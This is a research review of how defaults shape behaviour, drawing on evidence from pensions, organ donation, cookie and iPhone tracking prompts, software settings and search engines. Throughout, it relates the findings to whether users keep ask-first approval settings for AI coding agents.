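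More recent syntheses are larger. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was d = 0.27, which fell to almost zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, though that correction can go too far. Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, averaged 0.40 before correction, but the difference from other types was not statistically reliable. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues pooled 6,327 trials of nudges, financial incentives and other interventions, and found an average effect of 0.17 before adjusting for publication bias.

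These newer averages are too broad to replace the estimates of 0.62 to 0.68 for defaults, but they give some reason to suspect that those estimates are too high, because much of the research on both defaults and other nudges appeared in the same journals and under the same incentives.

### Decision time

The 29-point effect in the donation experiment came almost entirely from people who had two seconds to answer. White and colleagues had also randomly varied the time limit, and among participants who could take as long as they liked, the default made almost no difference. They ran two smaller experiments with the same limit, and then pooled all their data, including pilots:

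| Data | Participants | Donated with 2 seconds: opt-out / opt-in | Donated with no limit: opt-out / opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 119 | 73% / 31% | 50% / 57% |
| Experiment 3 | 222 | 86% / 32% | 74% / 57% |
| Experiment 4 | 637 | 86% / about 30% | 66% / 64% |
| All data | 2,359 | 78% / 33% | 61% / 51% |

The 30% for Experiment 4 is calculated from the other reported shares. Across all the data, the default effect was 45 points under the time limit and 10 points without it.

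Part of the difference may have arisen because the page moved on before some people who wanted to change the default could do so. In Experiment 3, people under the time limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with very little variation, which suggests that many ran out of time. Consistent with this, the effect in Experiment 4 was larger among people who did not know about the limit (65 points) than among those who did (46 points).

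In White and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people made decisions with no time limit. The default had no overall effect (50% against 48%), although people who answered in under 1.6 seconds tended to keep it. But keeping a default takes less time than clicking to change it, so this pattern does not show that deciding quickly caused people to keep it.

Two earlier studies by other researchers found that decision time had no effect. In one, on light bulbs, quick participants took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute. In the other, on hotel amenities, both groups took around five minutes. White and colleagues argue that none of these decisions was fast enough for time to matter.

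If so, a lack of time cannot explain the strongest default effects outside the laboratory. White and colleagues class enrolling in a pension as a long decision, yet defaults affect it greatly, and the Afghan employees had six months to change their savings rate. Whether people actually consider the choice may matter more. Participants with no time limit had to deal with the question before they could go on, whereas an employee can ignore a pension form for years.

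### From a single choice to daily use

A silent autonomy setting resembles the pension form, while an ask-first default is closer to the donation question. If so, the small default effect found without a time limit supports the prediction that users will change an ask-first default sooner than a silent one. But the comparison is loose, because an agent's prompt concerns only one action, and users can answer it quickly without thinking about the setting that produced it.

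Most default experiments record a single choice, and many of the choices are hypothetical. *Framing the Default*, a 2024 study by Chandrashekar and Fillon, had 1,072 participants, but their decisions about work and health were imagined. Such experiments can measure a default's effect at the moment of choice, but not whether people keep the default over time, because participants never have to live with the setting.

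Conti and colleagues distinguish choices that last without further effort from behaviour that people must repeat. They expect nudges to work better for lasting choices, although no one has yet tested their classification. An ask-first default involves both, because the setting lasts but users must keep reading the agent's requests.

Preferences may also change with use. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, but they lacked the data to test this. Someone installing a coding agent for the first time may have no view on how often it should ask, and will probably have one after a week of prompts. An experiment that recorded only the choice at installation would miss that change.

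In a hypothetical experiment, a company randomly assigns developers to start with either ask-first or AI-reviewed approval. On the first day, 34% of the ask-first group switch to AI-reviewed approval, and 60% of the other group keep it. The default effect is the difference, 26 percentage points, which is close to the pooled average. Over the next month, prompts lead half of the people still on ask-first in each group to switch, and nobody switches to ask-first. By the end of the month, 67% of the first group and 80% of the second use AI-reviewed approval. The default effect has halved to 13 points, and the share of the first group keeping its ask-first default has fallen from 66% to 33%.

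## Pension enrolment and organ donation under opt-out rules

Pension records can show whether a default effect lasts for years, because employers log each employee's contribution rate every month. Much of the research concerns the 401(k), an American workplace pension account. Under automatic enrolment, which makes these accounts opt-out, the employer signs employees up at a preset contribution rate and puts the money into a preset fund. Employees can change the rate or the fund, or stop saving.

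### The first months

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who joined a large American company before and after it introduced automatic enrolment. According to a later summary by Beshears and colleagues, 3 to 15 months after joining, 37% of the opt-in group were saving, compared with 86% of the automatic group. Nearly two-thirds of the automatic group had kept both the default rate and the default fund. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so the default must have led many people to it. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

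The company enrolled only new employees automatically, so participation rose much less across its whole workforce. In a later paper, Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that fifteen months after the change, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees and 11 points across the company.

Higher participation doesn't always mean that people save more. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews results from 13 articles on automatic enrolment in real workplaces. One office equipment company set its default at 2% of salary but added money to whatever employees saved up to 6%. After two to three years, 63% of savers in the opt-in group were contributing at least 6%, compared with 27% of savers in the automatic group. Part of the difference arises because automatic enrolment brought in people who would otherwise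 have saved nothing. But the share of all employees contributing at least 6% was also lower under automatic enrolment, at roughly 27% compared with 41%, so the low default probably led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

When the default contribution rate rises, employees cluster at the new rate instead. After a chemical company raised its default from 3% to 6%, the share of employees contributing exactly 3% fell from 28% to 4%, measured 15 to 24 months after they joined. The share contributing exactly 6% rose from 24% to 49%, and the share contributing more than 6% fell from 41% to 30%.

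### How the gap narrows

The gap in participation shrinks the longer employees stay. The review gives figures for three employers:

| Employer | Time since joining | Opt-in | Automatic enrolment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office equipment company | 6 months | 26% | 93% | 67 points |
| | 12 months | 38% | 96% | 58 points |
| | 36 months | 65% | 99% | 34 points |
| Chemical company | 3 months | 59% | 94% | 35 points |
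| | 12 months | 70% | 96% | 26 points |
| | 24 months | 75% | 97% | 22 points |
| US Army, civilian staff | 1–6 months | 45% | 91% | 46 points |
| | 7–12 months | 62% | 96% | 34 points |
| | 49–53 months | 76% | 94% | 18 points |

Almost all of the narrowing comes from opt-in employees signing up, and very little from automatically enrolled employees leaving. This is what one would expect if many of the opt-in employees had been procrastinating. The two companies' figures would miss some departures because they count anyone who ever took part, but the Army's figures count current savers and show only a small drop.

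People were more likely to leave the default contribution rate than to leave the plan. In the Army's automatic-enrolment group, 41% were contributing the default 3% after 7 to 12 months, and 27% after about four years. The share in the opt-in group was 5% both times. The default's effect on the rate therefore fell from 36 percentage points to 22, this time because people moved away from the default.

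People leave a default faster when it suits few of them. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British firm that enrolled new employees at a default contribution of 12% of pay. The firm matched only contributions between 12% and 18% of pay, so almost anyone would have done better by saving either less or more. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default rate. In six earlier studies with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% were still at the default after about a year.

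Two-thirds of the same employees kept the firm's default investment fund for the whole year, though most of those had changed their default contribution rate. They may have known roughly how much they wanted to save but had little idea how to invest it, or the fund may have suited them. Either way, unusual attentiveness alone does not explain why so many employees changed their contribution rate.

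Those who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than the researchers would have predicted from the rates other employees chose. Lower earners who switched chose rates further from 12% than higher earners did, which suggests that 12% suited lower earners less well and gave them more reason to leave. Beshears, Guo and colleagues conclude that lower earners found it harder to make an active decision, perhaps because they procrastinated more or knew less about finance.

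### What reaches retirement

Even a large effect on contributions may leave little extra money for retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much extra money remains, using nine natural experiments in which a firm changed its pension rules for new employees only. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment. Two that already had it added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate by 1% of income each year, up to a ceiling, unless the employee opts out. Three introduced both together. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

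The researchers followed employees for up to five years and simulated what those who remained would do afterwards. They calculated each employee's balance at the end of the job, assuming investment returns of 5% a year, and subtracted withdrawals. They then found the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance. For example, someone who saves 6% of salary for two years and cashes out half on leaving has an equivalent rate of 3%.

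On this measure, automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, escalation alone by 0.2%, and the two together by 0.8%. *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier draft, gives 0.3% for escalation. The 0.6% increase is modest but not trivial, at about 19% of what comparable employees saved under opt-in.

Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate for the four automatic enrolment firms shrinks as it takes in more of what employees do:

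| What the estimate includes | Extra saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Choices in the first year, projected forward | 2.2% |
| Actual choices over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer money that early leavers forfeit | 1.5% |
| Withdrawals, mostly on leaving | 0.6% |

Only the first drop, of 0.4 points, comes from contribution choices after the first year. Opt-in employees caught up, and many people in both groups kept adjusting their contribution rates. Among those still at the automatic enrolment firms after five years, about half had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month. Choukhmane found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British panel, with large gains at 12 months and modest ones at 36 months. Automatic enrolment still made savings considerably less unequal at 36 months, because it mainly affects people who would otherwise save little or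 nothing.

The next 0.3 points come from employees leaving before they could keep all of their employer's contributions. Many plans require several years of service for this, and between 43% and 90% of employees at the nine firms left within five years.

Withdrawals account for the remaining 0.9 points, more than half of the total fall. On average, people took out 42% of their savings in cash when they left a job. Part of this came from another default. During the study period, an employer could close a leaver's account if it held less than $1,000 and send a cheque, unless the person asked to move the money to another retirement account. Nearly all of the money in such accounts left the retirement system, compared with about half in accounts just above $1,000. The enrolment default could itself produce accounts this small, since a person who earns $30,000 and saves 2% has only $600 after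 a year, not counting any employer money.

The effect of automatic enrolment on savings can therefore fade for several reasons. Employees who cash out when they leave a job are not overriding the enrolment default, and may have kept it until their last day. Beshears and colleagues add that a withdrawal can be sensible, since people between jobs often need the money.

The exact estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. Only nine of the 86 policy changes that Choi and colleagues identified met their requirements, and the method assumes that people who leave find another job with the same type of plan and behave the same way there. The figure for escalation alone is especially uncertain because it rests on two firms and was 0.7% before the researchers adjusted for differences in pay, age and other characteristics.

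People can also offset new pension saving by borrowing more. Beshears and colleagues studied small British employers whose starting dates for automatic enrolment the government had assigned at random. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to debts such as credit cards and personal loans, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the new saving. Employees also defaulted on fewer loans and became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which makes the effect on their overall wealth hard to judge.

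Chetty and colleagues (2014) estimated that about 85% of people in Denmark were passive savers, who ignored tax incentives but largely went along with automatic contributions. The other 15% were active savers, who mostly responded to incentives by moving money between accounts. According to Choi and colleagues, the Danish research also found that when compulsory pension saving increased, people offset only about 30% of the increase by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. However, people could not opt out of this saving.

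### Yearly increases

An ordinary pension default requires one decision from employees. Automatic escalation raises their contributions every year, cutting take-home pay each time, so it is a closer comparison for a default that interrupts people. At the five firms with escalation, only 40% of employees still working there accepted the first increase. Across a group of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

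Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) had earlier estimated acceptance at about 85%. But Choi and colleagues explain that nearly all of the data in that study ended before the first increase was due, so it excluded people who opted out at the last moment or soon afterwards. The newer figures may be slightly too low, because they include employees already saving at or above the ceiling as non-accepters. At one firm, 17% of all employees accepted the first increase, compared with 43% of those below the ceiling.

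The decline fits the prediction that people abandon a default sooner when they repeatedly have to do or give up something to keep it. However, acceptance hardly changed in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, where it was 63% after one and two years and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have noticed the date of each increase more. That explanation would support the prediction, but they did not test it. Each increase also takes more of a person's pay, so some people may have left because of the amount rather than the repeated reminders.

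The share of employees who accepted automatic escalation also overstates its effect on saving. At the two firms that added escalation to existing automatic enrolment, 30% and 27% of employees raised their contributions by 1% on the first escalation date. Among employees who had joined before the policy, 3% and 2% did so on a comparable date. But average contributions in the two groups then grew at similar rates, because employees without escalation raised theirs at other times. Most of those who accepted escalation would apparently have raised their contributions anyway.

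### Opt-outs in Britain and Germany

Britain has required employers to enrol eligible staff automatically in a workplace pension since 2012. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment* (2026), slightly more than 40% of eligible employees in the private sector took part in 2012, and by 2024 the share had reached 89%. Across the public and private sectors, it was 90% in 2025. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* reports that about 11–12% of new savers opted out in the latest year. This opt-out rate has risen, but the share of existing savers who stop each quarter has stayed broadly stable.

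British employees also accepted contribution increases that might have led many Americans to opt out. As the minimum contribution rose from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8%, opt-outs did not rise significantly. But employees could not choose a rate below the minimum, and those who left the pension lost an employer contribution that had grown from 1% to 3% of pay. High retention may therefore reflect a shortage of good alternatives as well as inertia.

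High retention has not solved the undersaving that automatic enrolment was meant to address. The Institute for Fiscal Studies cites an official commission's estimate that 15 million working-age people are saving too little to avoid a significant fall in income when they retire. Many of them may be in a workplace pension, since a person can keep the default 8% contribution for a whole career and still not save enough.

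Germany is nearly the opposite case. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter) studied the introduction of automatic enrolment for low-income employees in the public pension system. Most people opted out, so the default would look like a failure judged by retention alone, but participation still rose by 23 percentage points.

The German default had more influence when people did not know whether they were enrolled and when saving brought a larger benefit. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues conclude that defaults are weaker when the options are simple and opting out is easy. The first result fits the idea that silent defaults last longer, but people who did not know their status may also differ in other ways, such as their interest in pensions.

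### Consent to organ donation

Unlike a pension contribution, donor status takes nothing from anyone's salary, and it has no practical effect until death. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) made it the standard example of how powerful defaults can be. In the paper's online experiment, 79% of people agreed to be donors when they had to make an active choice. The Decision Lab's *How default settings doubled organ donation rates in the US* notes that this did not differ significantly from the share under opt-out, so it was mainly the opt-in default that kept people from the answer they would otherwise have given.

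Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. In the four with opt-in systems, between 4% and 28% of people had consented to donate, with an average of about 15%. In the seven with opt-out systems, the range was 86% to nearly 100%, with an average of about 98%.

Everyone in the experiment answered a question, but the 98% is a retention rate. It counts everyone who had not opted out, including people who had never thought about donation or did not know the law. If 79% of people in the opt-out countries would agree when asked, as in the experiment, then about 19 in every 100 counted as donors but would have declined if asked. This estimate is rough because the experiment used hypothetical answers from a different population.

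The effect of this default also shows little sign of fading. Austria's consent rate was 99.98% in the 2003 comparison, and *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 99.5%. In neighbouring Germany, which has an opt-in system, 36% of people were registered.

### Countries that changed the law

If consent determined donation, a country that switched to opt-out should have seen many more donors. Earlier research gave this some support. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and concluded that consent, donation and transplant rates are all higher under opt-out. They also stressed that the default is one factor among many.

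Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because countries with different laws also differ in their hospitals, religions and causes of death. Studies over time avoid much of this problem, but in them a general rise in donation can look like an effect of the law. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with both problems in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They compared donation from deceased people before and after five countries switched to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales), allowing for each country's existing trend and for the pandemic.

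The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch to opt-out did not add to this. Dallacker and colleagues estimated that the odds fell by 1.7% with the switch, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6.6% to a rise of about 3.5%. The data were roughly 160 times more likely under a model that left out the change in the law than under one that included it. They also found that donations did not start to grow faster after the switch, which they checked in case the new default needed time to work.

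Only five of the 39 opt-out countries they considered had suitable data, however, and an average can hide differences between them. Güntürkün and colleagues give separate estimates for six places, comparing each with 18 countries that kept opt-in. The figures show the yearly change in donors per million people:

| Country | Start of opt-out | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
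| Argentina | December 2005 | **+5.22** | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | **+4.92** | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | **−3.25** | **−7.41** |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | **−2.20** |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | **−5.55** |
| Average | | +1.21 | **−4.59** |

Bold figures are statistically significant. Deceased donation rose in Wales and Argentina and fell in England, and the Dutch result could be due to chance. The average gain, about 7%, was not significant. Both studies therefore found no clear average increase, but in the second, the law may have helped in some places. Wales appears in both studies, and its good result does not show why it did better than its neighbours.

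The fall in living donors, most of whom give a kidney, is more surprising. Güntürkün and colleagues put it at 29% and argue that people feel less need to volunteer once they believe the new law has solved the shortage. In a survey of 435 people in Germany and Austria, Austrians were less willing than Germans to donate to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger while alive, but just as willing to donate to close family.

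That explanation seems unable to account for the whole effect. According to the same paper, altruistic donations made up about 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–2020. If willingness to give to close family did not change, losing every altruistic donor would reduce living donation by about a tenth, or somewhat more if the figure leaves out gifts to friends. Also, the three countries with a significant fall in living donors all switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic gave hospitals reason to postpone operations on healthy people. The comparison countries went through the pandemic too, but not necessarily to the same extent.

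### From consent to a transplant

A change in the default can greatly change a donor register without much effect on transplants, because most of the people on it will never be able to donate. Many deceased donors die in hospital after a stroke or a road accident, while their organs are still healthy. Staff must recognise a possible donor, speak to the relatives and arrange for a surgical team to recover the organs, and if any of these steps fails, the person's registered status makes no difference.

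Relatives can block donation even under opt-out. Chile, Sweden and Wales all require their consent, and all six places in the newer study began with a system that let families override presumed consent. The default therefore determines the outcome only when neither the dead person nor the family has expressed a wish. Dallacker and colleagues cite an estimate that, where hospitals respect families' preferences, switching to opt-out would by itself increase organ recovery by 0% to 5%.

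Opt-out rules can also make the family's decision harder. A person who never opted out may have agreed to donate, forgotten to opt out or not known they could, so relatives are less sure what the person wanted than if they had signed a register. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw presumed consent as a weaker and more ambiguous sign of a person's wishes than explicit consent. Families who are unsure of their relative's wishes are more likely to refuse donation.

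An invented example with 100 possible donors shows how this could cancel out the gain:

| Status of the person who has died | Opt-in: people | Opt-in: families agree | Opt-out: people | Opt-out: families agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up as a donor | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Took no action | 70 | 35 | 85 | 51 |
| Opted out | – | – | 5 | 0 |
| **Donors** | | **62** | | **60** |

Switching to opt-out raises the share of people who count as willing from 30% to 95%, but the number of donors falls by two. Families of people who took no action agree to donation more often under opt-out (60%, compared with 50% under opt-in), so presuming consent has some influence. But fewer people sign up when the law already treats them as donors, and their families then lack the clearest evidence of what they wanted.

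Similarly, an AI agent's autonomy setting may not achieve its purpose on its own. An ask-first default only guarantees that certain requests reach a person. Whether it prevents a harmful action depends on what that person does with the request, just as an organ donation depends on a conversation in a hospital.

Spain, which has the highest donation rate in the world, shows how much the other steps matter. It adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations only began to rise ten years later. Researchers credit the growth to other changes, including a national network of transplant coordinators and education programmes. Dallacker and colleagues recommend that countries considering opt-out also invest in hospitals and train staff to talk to bereaved relatives.

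They also suggest replacing the default with an active choice, such as requiring people to record a yes or no when they renew an identity card. If 79 of the 100 people in the example said yes, as in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, and nine in ten families respected that answer, there would be about 71 donors. Real choices might well differ from the hypothetical ones in the experiment, and the 21 people who said no could not become donors even if their families would have agreed.

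## How often users change privacy and software settings

Privacy and software settings often work silently. Someone who once let a phone share data with advertisers sees no deduction from their pay and gets no yearly reminder. If silent defaults last longest, people should keep these settings for a long time.

### Consent to more surveys

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to refuse, 96% did. The gap looks like a default effect of 48 percentage points, but the two versions also had different wording. Two more versions, in which the box started ticked, help to separate the default from the wording:

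| Wording beside the box | Agreed when the box started empty | Agreed when the box started ticked |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 48% | 74% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 96% | 69% |

When the wording is held constant, the default effect is 26 or 27 points, close to the average in the pooled experiments. A second experiment, with "yes" and "no" buttons, gave effects of about 29 and 33 points. It also included an active choice, in which neither answer was preselected. With the "Notify me" wording, 89% agreed both in that condition and when "yes" was preselected. However, everyone in the panel had already volunteered for surveys, so the results provide little evidence about consent to more sensitive uses of data.

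Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023, *Defaults versus framing*) repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no default effect, with 60.5% agreeing under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. Wording had a large effect, with 92% agreeing to the "Notify me" version and 29% to the "Do NOT notify me" version. Many people may have misread the negative question, since they had to answer "no" to get more surveys.

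The same team did reproduce Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation result, but the gap was 11 points instead of 40. In another test, about receiving information on organ donation, 50% agreed under opt-out and 37% under opt-in, although the paper's abstract says this test failed to find a default effect.

### Cookie notices

Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, and advertisers can use them to follow a person from site to site. European law requires consent for most of this tracking, so websites show notices asking for it. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website.

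One experiment by Utz and colleagues compared a notice whose boxes for analytics, social media and marketing started ticked with the same notice with the boxes empty. Among visitors who submitted an all-or-nothing answer, 84% accepted everything when the boxes started ticked, and 0.2% did when they started empty. In about 3 million records that the team obtained from Cookiebot, a company that supplies notices to websites, the figures were 99% and 6%. This comparison was not randomised, because each website chose its own design, but it covers 2,000 sites.

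These gaps are about three times the average default effect, but they exclude everyone who ignored the notice, and most visitors to the shopping site normally left within ten seconds. Of all visitors who saw a notice with ticked boxes, around 30% on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. The default effect was 84 percentage points among people who submitted an answer, but about 10 points among everyone who saw the notice on a computer.

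Many people seem to have clicked just to get rid of the notice. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked a notice said they did so because it annoyed them. Pressing "Submit" was the quickest way to dismiss this notice, and which boxes were ticked determined whether that meant consent or refusal. Some people also misunderstood the effect of refusing, as 28 of 94 wrongly expected that it would keep them out of the website.

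A website can also discourage refusal without pre-ticking any boxes. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their everyday browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but in 93% of cases they never went beyond the first.

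The participants were mostly students, many recruited through a computer science mailing list, and Nouwens and colleagues expected them to handle the pop-ups better than most people would. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants. The design the researchers tested was common. Of 680 British websites they examined in September 2019, only 12.6% made refusing as easy as accepting, and 56% had optional boxes already ticked.

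The study also compared pop-ups that blocked the page with banners that people could ignore. People ignored the banners almost four times as often as the pop-ups, but those who answered were equally likely to consent in either case.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could read an identifier that let advertisers follow the user across apps, unless the user turned this off in the phone's settings. Since then, Apple has required apps to ask permission first, through a prompt with one button to allow tracking and one to refuse it. Users can also block all such requests in their settings. The prompt is an active choice because neither answer is preselected, although people usually call the new system opt-in.

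Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the change with records from an advertising platform. They counted ad impressions, the individual chances to show someone an advertisement, so people who used their phones heavily counted for more. In the United States, the trackable share of impressions on Apple devices fell from 74% on 1 April 2021 to 17% a year later. Of every 100 impressions on the later date:

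| Group | Impressions |
|---|---|
| All users of Apple devices | 100 |
| Adults | 93 |
| Adults who had not blocked requests | 50 |
| Adults whom the app had asked | 47 |
| Adults who had allowed tracking | 17 |

The consent rate is 17% across all impressions, but 36% among people whom the app asked. The first rate is useful to an advertiser who wants to know how many people it can track, and the second to someone studying how people respond to the prompt.

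Published rates differ for the same reason. In *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, Rosenfelder, of the measurement company AppsFlyer, reports that 40% of people who saw the prompt agreed, or 30% when people whom apps could not ask are included. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) reports that 35% of people shown the prompt agreed in the second quarter of 2025. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*, that rate had reached 38% by the first quarter of 2026. AppsFlyer and Adjust both sell services to advertisers, but their figures are close to the 36% that Kraft and colleagues found.

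A much lower US opt-in rate, 4%, circulated soon after the change. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* attributes it to Flurry Analytics and describes it as a share of mobile device users. Many of those users had probably not yet seen a prompt.

Even with the same denominator, rates vary widely. Adjust reports 50% in Brazil and 27% in Australia. It also reports 50% for sports games and 14% for education apps. IT Brief UK gives AppsFlyer's 2025 rates as just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Apple fixes the prompt's format, so much of this variation probably comes from what people think of tracking and of each app. Timing may also matter. AppsFlyer found that 45% agreed when the prompt came after they had started using an app, compared with 36% when it came at the start. However, people who stay long enough to see a later prompt may like the app more.

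Apple's prompt asks whether an app may "track" the user, which makes refusal more likely. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either this prompt or the one that Apple uses for personalised advertising in its own apps. The tracking prompt lowered agreement by 12.4 points. Italy's competition regulator, the AGCM (2025), found that Apple's system forces developers to ask twice for the same purpose, because Apple's prompt does not satisfy privacy law. Its French counterpart, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million and criticised the multiple pop-ups that resulted (*Targeted advertising*). But even if the wording accounts for 12 points of the refusals, about half of the Americans asked would still have refused.

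### How much inertia privacy settings show

Under Apple's old system, 79% of adult traffic came from people who had left tracking on. A year after the change, 46% came from people who had blocked all tracking requests, and 64% of the rest refused when an app asked. If the people whom apps had not asked would have answered the same way, about 81% of adult traffic came from people who did not want tracking. Only 21% had come from people who turned tracking off under the old system, so roughly three-quarters of those who did not want it had apparently left it on.

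This is strong evidence of inertia, although some people may have changed their minds during the year. It doesn't show that people will accept whatever privacy setting a company prefers. Once a clear prompt let people refuse with one tap, most refused what app developers wanted. In the cookie experiments, few people looked for a hidden option to refuse, but many used one on the first page. The ease of refusing can therefore matter as much as the default.

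Willis writes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but want many of its benefits. People with such mixed feelings may well choose whichever option is easier, which would add to the influence of design.

The rise in blocking from 21% to 46% also weakly supports the prediction that people abandon a default sooner when it keeps interrupting them. Kraft and colleagues suggest that people may have blocked all requests because so many prompts annoyed them, or because they cared about privacy and expected to refuse anyway. The first explanation would support the prediction. But the setting's meaning had changed, and Apple's new policy may have made more people aware of it.

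If prompts did drive iPhone users to block tracking requests, they led to a stricter setting, because users can stop the prompts by refusing every app at once. For someone using a coding agent, the easiest way to stop prompts is often to approve more actions in advance, so the same annoyance could lead to a more permissive setting.

Repetition may not weaken defaults. *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* reports an online experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to link sensitive answers to their personal information. The researchers expected the default to lose influence with repeated exposure, but its effect grew. Recurring security prompts differ from the decisions in this experiment because they also delay people's work.

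AI chatbots also have silent privacy settings, such as whether a company may train its models on a user's conversations or whether the chatbot remembers earlier ones. As with the 79% for iPhones, even if most users kept the defaults, that alone would not show what they want. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users to choose, with equally prominent buttons, and comparing their choices with everyone else's settings.

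### The Microsoft Word claim

Outside privacy, a common claim is that fewer than 5% of people change any of their software settings. It comes from *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), a blog post about a study from what Spool calls the early days of personal computers. Spool's team asked people to find the file in which Microsoft Word stored their settings and email it in, and several hundred did. A program then compared more than 150 settings with the defaults and found that fewer than 5% of these people had changed any.

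The study's strength is that it examined people's settings files instead of relying on what they remembered. But Spool gives no date, exact number of participants or version of Word, and does not explain how the team found the participants. Nobody can check the analysis without the data. People who could locate a settings file and email it were probably more comfortable with computers than most, so the share of all Word users who changed their settings might have been even lower.

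Spool also mentions that programmers and designers were an exception, almost always changing their settings and often changing more than 40% of the settings available. For this to be consistent with the 5% figure, these two groups must have made up about 5% of the participants or less. A sample with many programmers would therefore have given a very different result. Since coding agents are used mainly by programmers, the 5% figure is a poor guide to how many of their users will keep a default.

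Microsoft's *Running With the Popular Crowd*, a post about the options in Word 2007, says that most people don't change options, but it does not confirm the 5% figure. Spool says that later versions of the experiment also found that users rarely change their settings, but again gives no numbers.

Word could save documents automatically to protect people from losing work in a crash, but this feature was off by default. Participants in Spool's interviews said they had left it off because they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for the default. But according to Spool's contacts at the company, a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, which set the feature to "off", and nobody ever supplied the intended values.

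### Staying with a search engine

Settings files show what people kept, but rarely why. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to find out why people stay with Google. They recruited 2,354 people through an online survey panel and recorded their searches with a browser extension. At the start, 96% used Google for most searches. Three of the randomly assigned groups matter most here:

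| Treatment of Google users | Moved to Bing at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Required to choose a search engine | 1.2% | Bing's share of searches stayed very low |
| Paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then required to choose | 58% | 33% of those who had moved chose to stay |
| Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left alone | 81% | Bing had 46% of their searches after two months |

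When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine and guided them through the change, almost none left Google. If they had stayed mainly because switching was a nuisance or because they had never thought about it, many should have left. Yet 56% had given the browser's default as a reason for using Google. A person can truthfully give that reason and still choose the same product when it is not the default.

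The second group's results suggest that many people had preferred Google before the trial because they were unfamiliar with Bing. This group faced the same choice as the first, but after two weeks with Bing, and a third of those who had switched decided to keep it. Their ratings of Bing had also risen. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

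People in the third group had to act to get Google back, and 46% of those who had accepted the change still used Bing at the end. Of these, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. This suggests that about 19 in every 100 people who had accepted the change stayed with Bing through inertia, and about 17 because they preferred it.

A comparison with the second group gives a smaller estimate of inertia. Among people who accepted payment for the two-week trial and met its conditions, Bing had 35% of searches at the end of the study, 11 percentage points less than in the third group. The estimates need not match because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, and the two groups spent different lengths of time with Bing before they could freely return to Google.

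Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and concluded that switching took negligible effort but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. Inattention affects market shares only if those users would prefer a different search engine. Bing users, most of whom had kept the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, were more likely than Google users to prefer the other search engine, and 14% of them moved to Google when they had to choose.

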